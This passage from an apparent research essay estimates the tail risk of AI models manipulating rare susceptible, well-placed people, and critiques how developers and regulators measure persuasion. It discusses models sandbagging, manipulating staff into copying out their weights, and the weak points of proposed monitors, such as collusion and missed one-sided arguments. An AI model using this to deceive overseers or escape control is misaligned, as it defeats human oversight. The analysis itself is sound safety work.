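Well-placed people can also pay for advice, but the evidence that this protects them is weak. The NASD researchers asked eleven questions about what sources people consulted before investing, and victims of investment fraud differed clearly from non-victims on only three. Victims were more likely to read material from unknown sales agents, attend free seminars and rely on their own experience. They consulted financial planners and stockbrokers about as often as non-victims did, although a survey this small could have missed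 a moderate difference.

Financial Planning's *Highly confident investors struggle to detect fraud, FINRA finds* notes that firms have particular trouble preventing fraud when victims authorise the payments themselves. A victim with authority over other people's money can authorise payments on a much larger scale.

### A bank chief executive and a technology investor

Between May and July 2023, Shan Hanes, chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank in Elkhart, Kansas, sent $47.1 million of the bank's money to a cryptocurrency wallet. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Former CEO of Failed Bank Sentenced to Prison* (2024) reports 11 transfers, while an earlier U.S. Department of Justice statement gives ten. *A courtroom of relief* (Mendoza, 2024, Associated Press) reports that scammers ran the accounts that received the money.

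The bank failed, and a judge sentenced Hanes to 293 months in prison for embezzlement. The U.S. Department of Justice later said that investors had lost about $9 million. The FBI recovered just over $8 million. Dozens of people whose savings Hanes had taken learned in court that they would get their money back. One couple was owed almost $450,000.

Hanes was a senior banker in a regulated industry, and neither his experience nor the bank's controls stopped the transfers in time. His job also greatly increased the damage, because he could send the bank's money, while an ordinary victim can usually lose only what he owns or can borrow.

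His case is less clear evidence of susceptibility. He knew the money wasn't his, and prosecutors said he schemed to hide the losses and called him a "master manipulator". The public statements don't establish how far the scammers deceived him and how far he was knowingly gambling with other people's savings. They also don't mention a chatbot.

The other case involved a chatbot but no known harm to others. In July 2025 the managing partner of an investment firm that had backed OpenAI posted a video about a hidden "non-governmental system" that he said had harmed more than 7,000 people and "extinguished" 12 lives. He also posted long replies from ChatGPT that resembled entries in an online collection of horror fiction.

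Wilkins reports in *A Prominent OpenAI Investor Appears to Be Suffering a ChatGPT-Related Mental Health Crisis* that several people in the technology industry publicly worried about the investor and that some blamed ChatGPT. One of them couldn't tell whether his video was performance art. The investor didn't reply to a request for comment. The article gives no diagnosis and doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused his beliefs.

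He had considerable leverage because his firm had made OpenAI the largest holding in two of its funds. Nothing in the article suggests that he used this leverage to harm anyone. His peers reacted within days because his posts were public. They might have noticed nothing if he had shared his thoughts only with ChatGPT.

### Why famous cases can't give a value for k

These cases prove that a well-placed person can make a disastrous decision or alarm his peers, but they can't show how common this is, because journalists are far more likely to report on a bank's chief executive than on a retired bus driver with the same beliefs.

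Suppose k is really 1, so that 1.2 of the 120,000 susceptible users are well placed. If each well-placed case has a 50% chance of reaching the news and every other case has a 1 in 10,000 chance, we would expect 0.6 news stories about well-placed people and 12 about everyone else. Well-placed people would feature in about 5% of the stories while making up 0.001% of users. Someone who treated the stories as a fair sample would conclude that k was nearly 5,000.

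Some biases work in the opposite direction. A company may let a confused executive retire quietly. If a model persuades an official to make a decision that looks reasonable, nobody may realise anything went wrong.

To estimate k properly, researchers would have to examine everyone in a defined group, such as all the managers of a country's water plants, and compare them with the public on the same measure. The Swedish studies come close to this for health, but a similar study of extreme susceptibility would find very few cases. If a perfect test of all 12,000 well-placed users found one susceptible person, the 95% confidence interval for k would run from about 0.02 to 4.6.

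### Going through someone else

A model could also reach a well-placed person through somebody who is easier to influence. If each of the 120,000 susceptible users knows 150 people, and one in 100,000 of those acquaintances is well placed, there would be about 180 pairs of a susceptible user and a well-placed acquaintance. The expected number of people who are both susceptible and well placed is only 1.2.

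Assuming the model always succeeds with susceptible people, this route matters more than the direct one only if the susceptible person can persuade the well-placed one more than about once in 150 tries. A husband or a trusted assistant might well manage that for a modest request, but a casual acquaintance with a strange story probably wouldn't. When Blake Lemoine emailed about 200 colleagues at Google about LaMDA, nobody replied. The intermediary may also garble the message, or give the well-placed person a chance to notice that something is wrong.

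The intermediary doesn't have to be unusually susceptible either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots can get ordinary people to sign real petitions, so a model might get thousands of people to write to the same official. *How Responsive are Political Elites?* (Costa, 2017) pooled experiments on how officials respond to messages from the public. Getting a reply is much easier than changing a decision, but an official who receives 5,000 sincere letters may reasonably conclude that the public cares about the subject.

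### Well-placed people on a bad day

Most of these calculations treat susceptibility as fixed, but it also depends on temporary circumstances. If an average of 1.2 well-placed users are extremely susceptible at any given moment, and these spells last a month each and occur at random, about 14 well-placed users will go through one in a year. Even if k is only 0.1, the expected number for the year is 1.4.

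Selection does little to prevent a well-placed person from becoming susceptible for a time, because she was well when the board or the voters chose her. Removing her may take longer than the episode lasts. Hanes, for example, made all his transfers within about three months.

A model would still have to make its attempt at the right time, which is easier if the well-placed person talks to it every day.

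Emergencies can also increase leverage and susceptibility at the same time. Suppose a finance minister can do grave damage in only two weeks of the year, during a banking crisis, and is badly short of sleep for four weeks, including those two. If the timing were unrelated, the two periods would overlap by about one day on average. They actually overlap by 14 days, so k for her is 13. However, a crisis also tends to bring more people into each decision, and at least one of them may be better rested.

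## What an inability claim must show when the tail counts

A developer making an inability argument has to decide how rarely a model must succeed at manipulating people for the risk to be acceptable. Dassanayake and colleagues give the example of requiring evaluators to be 99% confident that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each manipulation task.

### Passing the 0.1% test

If a model's true success rate were 0.1%, the chance that n independent attempts would all fail is 0.999^n, which falls to 1% when n is about 4,600. That many failures in a row would therefore show with 99% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. If the model succeeded once, evaluators would need about 6,600 attempts to show the same thing. Persuasion trials have already recruited more people than that, so a developer could run this test.

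But 0.1% of 1.2 billion users is 1.2 million people, and 0.1% of 5,000 employees is five. A model could also be well below the threshold and still dangerous. If its true success rate were one in 10,000, it would have a 63% chance of failing all 4,600 attempts, but if it tried once with each of the 1.2 billion users, it would succeed with about 120,000.

Suppose a developer wants the expected number of successes to be below one in 100 when the model tries once with each of N people. The success rate must then be below 0.01/N. To be 99% confident of this, the developer needs about 460 × N failures in a row (4.6 divided by 0.01/N).

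| Population | People | Expected successes at 0.1% | Success rate needed | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key staff | 100 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 |
| Employees | 5,000 | 5 | 1 in 500,000 | 2.3 million |
| Well-placed users (illustrative) | 12,000 | 12 | 1 in 1.2 million | 5.5 million |
| Contractors | 50,000 | 50 | 1 in 5 million | 23 million |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | 1.2 billion | 1.2 million | 1 in 120 billion | 550 billion |

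The last test would need far more participants than there are people alive. The test for key staff would need fewer participants than the largest persuasion trial had, but they would have to be about as easy to influence as the key staff, and there are only 100 key staff.

Dassanayake and colleagues were writing about a developer's employees, not the public, and they didn't claim that 0.1% would be low enough for every harm. Their other example is a limit of one in a million on the yearly chance that a model copies its weights out of the company. If 0.1% of attempts to manipulate an employee succeeded, and each success led to the weights being copied out, the model could make only one attempt every 1,000 years without exceeding that limit. At that success rate, a developer would need other safeguards that prevent nearly all attempts or stop nearly all successes from doing damage.

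The result also depends on who takes part. Dassanayake and colleagues recommend that capability tests use people who represent a typical employee. Suppose 1% of a company's 5,000 employees each have a one in ten chance of giving in, and nobody else would. A test with only typical employees would never record a success, but across the whole company the model would succeed with five people on average. For tests of safeguards, Dassanayake and colleagues recommend participants who are at least as susceptible as the most susceptible employee. Inability tests need the same stricter standard if one success is enough to cause the harm.

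A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. One way to check is to add random noise to the model's weights. A model that lacks the skill should gradually get worse, while a sandbagging model may briefly improve because the noise disrupts the sandbagging. Dassanayake and colleagues caution that such checks are not yet reliable enough for a safety case.

### From a conversation to a grave harm

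A success rate is only one part of the risk. The expected number of grave harms is roughly

people reached × attempts per person × success rate × leverage × failure of checks.

Here, leverage is the share of people who could cause the harm if they tried, and failure of checks is the chance that nobody stops them. A developer who has measured only the success rate has to assume the worst about attempts, leverage and checks. The next table starts with those worst-case assumptions for a model with 1.2 billion users, then adds one invented limit at a time.

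| What the developer can show | Expected grave harms |
|---|---|
| At most 0.1% of attempts succeed | 1.2 million |
| Also, only 1 user in 100,000 could cause the harm | 12 |
| Also, the model tries with at most 1 user in 1,000 | 0.012 |
| Also, checks stop nine in ten people who try | 0.0012 |

The success rate is the same in every row, and it is not nearly low enough to meet the risk target of 0.01 by itself. Limiting leverage and attempts brings the risk almost down to the target, and adding checks brings it well below.

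We can multiply these limits only if each one holds among well-placed users. Suppose the model tries to influence all 12,000 well-placed users and nobody else. It then makes attempts with one user in 100,000, far below the limit of one in 1,000, but the expected number of harms before any checks is 12 instead of 0.012. A developer therefore has to show that attempts are rare among well-placed users. The limit on the success rate has to hold for them too, and whether it does depends on k, the link between susceptibility and leverage.

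For a harm that almost anyone could commit, such as attacking a stranger, the need for leverage provides no protection. If the model's success rate is 0.1% and checks stop nine people in ten, it could try to influence only about 100 people, or one user in 12 million, before the expected number of harms exceeded 0.01.

### The evidence for each part of the chain

Developers know roughly how many people their models reach and can reduce that number by limiting a release, but they are much less certain about every other part of the chain.

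Attempts are the easiest of these to test because they can be tested without human participants. To be 99% confident that a model tries to manipulate fewer than one user in 100,000, a developer would need about 460,000 conversations without an attempt. The developer could simulate these conversations or replay them from logs, but would still need a reliable way to recognise an attempt.

Existing tests are much rougher. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) told models from late 2025 to argue for serious crimes. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost always refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly before replying, but about 25% of the time when set to reason at length, so a limit that a developer measures at one setting may not hold at another.

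These results show that training can make a model refuse such orders, but a misaligned model wouldn't need an order. Anthropic (2026) tested models from six developers in simulations to see whether they would act on their own motives. The researchers chose conditions that might bring out bad behaviour, so the results can't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested.

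The evidence on success rates comes from persuasion trials, which mostly measure opinions and small commitments. In mid-2025, Dassanayake and colleagues knew of no test in which a model manipulated people in order to disable oversight, steal data or copy its own weights.

Leverage is easiest to limit inside a company. A developer can list every employee who can copy a model's weights, shorten that list, and require several people on it to approve each copy. It has no such list for the public, and it can't change who controls a waterworks.

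For checks on conversations with staff, Dassanayake and colleagues propose five safeguards. The table gives their expectations, which they hadn't tested.

| Safeguard | How it works | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A second model reads conversations and flags manipulation | Bribes and threats | It may not notice that a fact is missing |
| Paraphrasing | A second model rewrites messages in neutral language | Emotional appeals | Lies and bribes survive the rewriting |
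| Inquiry | A second model questions a claim before staff see it | Lies | The two models might collude |
| Memory removal | A second model deletes personal details from the first model's memory | Blackmail and tailored appeals | It may delete useful information |
| Training | Staff learn to recognise and report manipulation | Bribes and threats | Deception is hard to recognise |

None of the five seems strong against an argument that is sound but one-sided. Such an argument would be hard for a monitor to flag because it looks like the help staff want from the model. Checks on the resulting action are probably more dependable. For example, a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights works the same way whether the model used a lie, a bribe or a good argument, although the model might win over both people.

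### How developers and regulators treat manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Under version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and the change is likely to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory.

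The word "systematically" seems to describe a model that regularly influences people. A model that drove one user in a million to do something drastic might not qualify, though among 1.2 billion users that could be 1,200 people. "Expected harm" could cover rare cases, but only if evaluators estimate them. The level also concerns people who misuse a model. The framework addresses misaligned models separately, by testing whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight.

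Google DeepMind measures manipulation with odds ratios. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a trial with 610 participants in the UK, of whom 189 read flashcards and 421 talked to a model that was trying to persuade them and could use manipulative tactics. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a highest odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. This was below the alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level, but the card doesn't give a number for the threshold.

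Odds ratios hide rare strong responders, just as averages do. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't. If 20% of people who read the cards changed their minds, their odds would be 0.25. An odds ratio of 3.6 would raise the odds to 0.9 for people who talked to the model, so about 47% of them would have changed their minds. If the model also changed the mind of one strong responder in every 1,000 people, the ratio would rise only to about 3.61.

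The trial was also small. Even if none of the 421 people had an extreme response, the true rate could be as high as 0.7% by the rule of three, or about 8.5 million of 1.2 billion users. Kowal and colleagues point out that the estimated odds of some changes in belief roughly doubled between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind found no statistically significant difference between the two models, but the error bars were so wide that the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

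Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of its capability levels as acceptable to deploy. It considers deployment size only for models that have reached one, so the same result on manipulation would clear a model for 1,000 users or a billion. It also argues that harm from manipulation tends to develop slowly and that society can defend itself. This argument is more convincing for election propaganda than for a single act of sabotage.

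*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the company's framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. Google DeepMind still assesses manipulation, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on it. However, the report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has separate parts only for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

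Akbulut and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results. It covers attempts to influence either large populations or important decision-makers, so both scale and leverage count. But it lets developers choose their own measures and doesn't require averages, odds ratios or tail measures.

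OpenAI included persuasion among the risks it tracked in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, but removed it in April 2025. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political uses and investigations of misuse. The April 2025 version has no measure of persuasion. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania come closer to measuring the tail, but they don't measure ChatGPT's influence.

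Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but it set no threshold for persuasion, and therefore no measure of it, because the company thought the capability was too poorly understood.

Other developers test for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside cyberattacks and weapons, and Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of serious risk.

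### Better evidence and its ethical limits

The easiest improvement would be to publish more from trials that researchers have already run. Besides the average, they could report how many people in each group moved by more than 50 points, gave away their whole bonus, or agreed to every request. Future trials could all include the same harmless but unusual request, so that researchers could combine the results. If 100,000 people took part and nobody complied, researchers could be 99% confident that the compliance rate was below about one in 22,000. That limit would still allow about 55,000 cases among 1.2 billion users, but it is about 20 times stricter than the 0.1% threshold.

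Trials could also recruit people who are probably more susceptible. Suppose a high-risk group makes up 1% of users and includes everyone who might comply with a request. If 460 people from this group all refused, researchers could be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of the group would comply, or fewer than 0.01% of all users. That is a tenth of the limit from 4,600 ordinary participants.

A trial like this might recruit people who have recovered from a psychotic episode and can give informed consent. The model could try to convince them of something trivial, such as a change in a shop's opening hours, while a clinician watched and could stop the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues ended their sessions with an explanatory video and a compulsory quiz to check that participants understood what had happened. A high-risk group would also need follow-up over several weeks. Even so, the trial would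 have to exclude people in the middle of an episode.

Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing staff by hiding a second task inside ordinary work. An employee might ask a model to help debug a program, while the model secretly tries to get her to reveal a code that looks like a password but opens nothing. The request should seem slightly suspicious, because agreeing to an obviously innocent request would prove little and almost everyone would refuse an outrageous one.

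A test that uses a fake password may overestimate how many people would do something worse, which is the safer error. If nobody reveals a fake password, it seems unlikely that many would reveal a real one. But the test could also underestimate that number, because an employee who thinks the company is mistreating a conscious AI might help it escape, yet refuse to share a password for an ordinary debugging job.

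People are harder to manipulate when they know they are in a manipulation study. To reduce this effect, a company could tell staff that some sessions during the year will be tests, without saying which, and promise not to punish anyone who fails. But it couldn't ethically blackmail them. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest using another AI as the target in tests of blackmail, bribery and other coercion, though a language model playing a frightened engineer may not respond as a real engineer would.

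Chat logs could provide evidence about people no trial would recruit. Researchers could follow the same consenting users for a year and count how many users, rather than how many conversations, showed a new false belief, action on that belief, or a new tendency to follow the chatbot's instructions. They could also check whether the model gave different advice to users who had revealed an important job or a personal crisis. An independent group could do this and publish only totals, to protect users' privacy. The researchers would need to decide in advance what to do if they found someone in danger, and helping that person might change the result they were measuring.

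### Whether averages still reassure

The strongest argument for relying on averages is that grave acts may be much harder to elicit than opinions. In the first petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a chatbot raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. Suppose there are six steps from signing a petition to sabotaging a power station, and each one makes people ten times less likely to comply. The success rate would then be about one in 8 million, or roughly 150 of 1.2 billion users. If only one user in 100,000 could sabotage a power station, the expected number of cases would be 0.0015, even if the model tried to persuade every user and no safeguard stopped anyone.

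This is a reasonable guess for ordinary users, and it would make many catastrophes very unlikely. But nobody has measured the six steps, and they may be much smaller for a few people. If one user in 100,000 had a one in 1,000 chance of complying, that group would add 12 people to the 150, and a model that targeted them could get most of its successes among well-placed users with very few attempts. The argument also depends on the limit on leverage, because 150 successes would be a disaster if anyone could carry out the attack.

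Kowal and colleagues argue that a model that promotes serious crimes could do great harm even if it rarely succeeds. No feasible trial could show a success rate as low as one in 120 billion, so a developer who claims that the rate is low enough is relying on an extrapolation.

Supporters of an inability claim could object that no technology with a billion users could meet such a standard, since nobody has proved that phone calls will never be used to talk someone into a massacre. This is a good reason not to demand near-certainty about every harm. They could also point out that chatbots already have this many users without a known catastrophe of this kind. That is reassuring about chatbots that influence people by accident, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that is trying to influence them.

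The disagreement is smaller for a specific harm in a specific setting. If a developer has 100 key staff, requires three of them to approve any copying of the weights, and logs every request, a moderately low success rate at persuading staff might be enough to support an inability claim. Persuasion trials can't show that a model couldn't talk any of 1.2 billion users into violence, so a developer would have to show instead that the model almost never tries.
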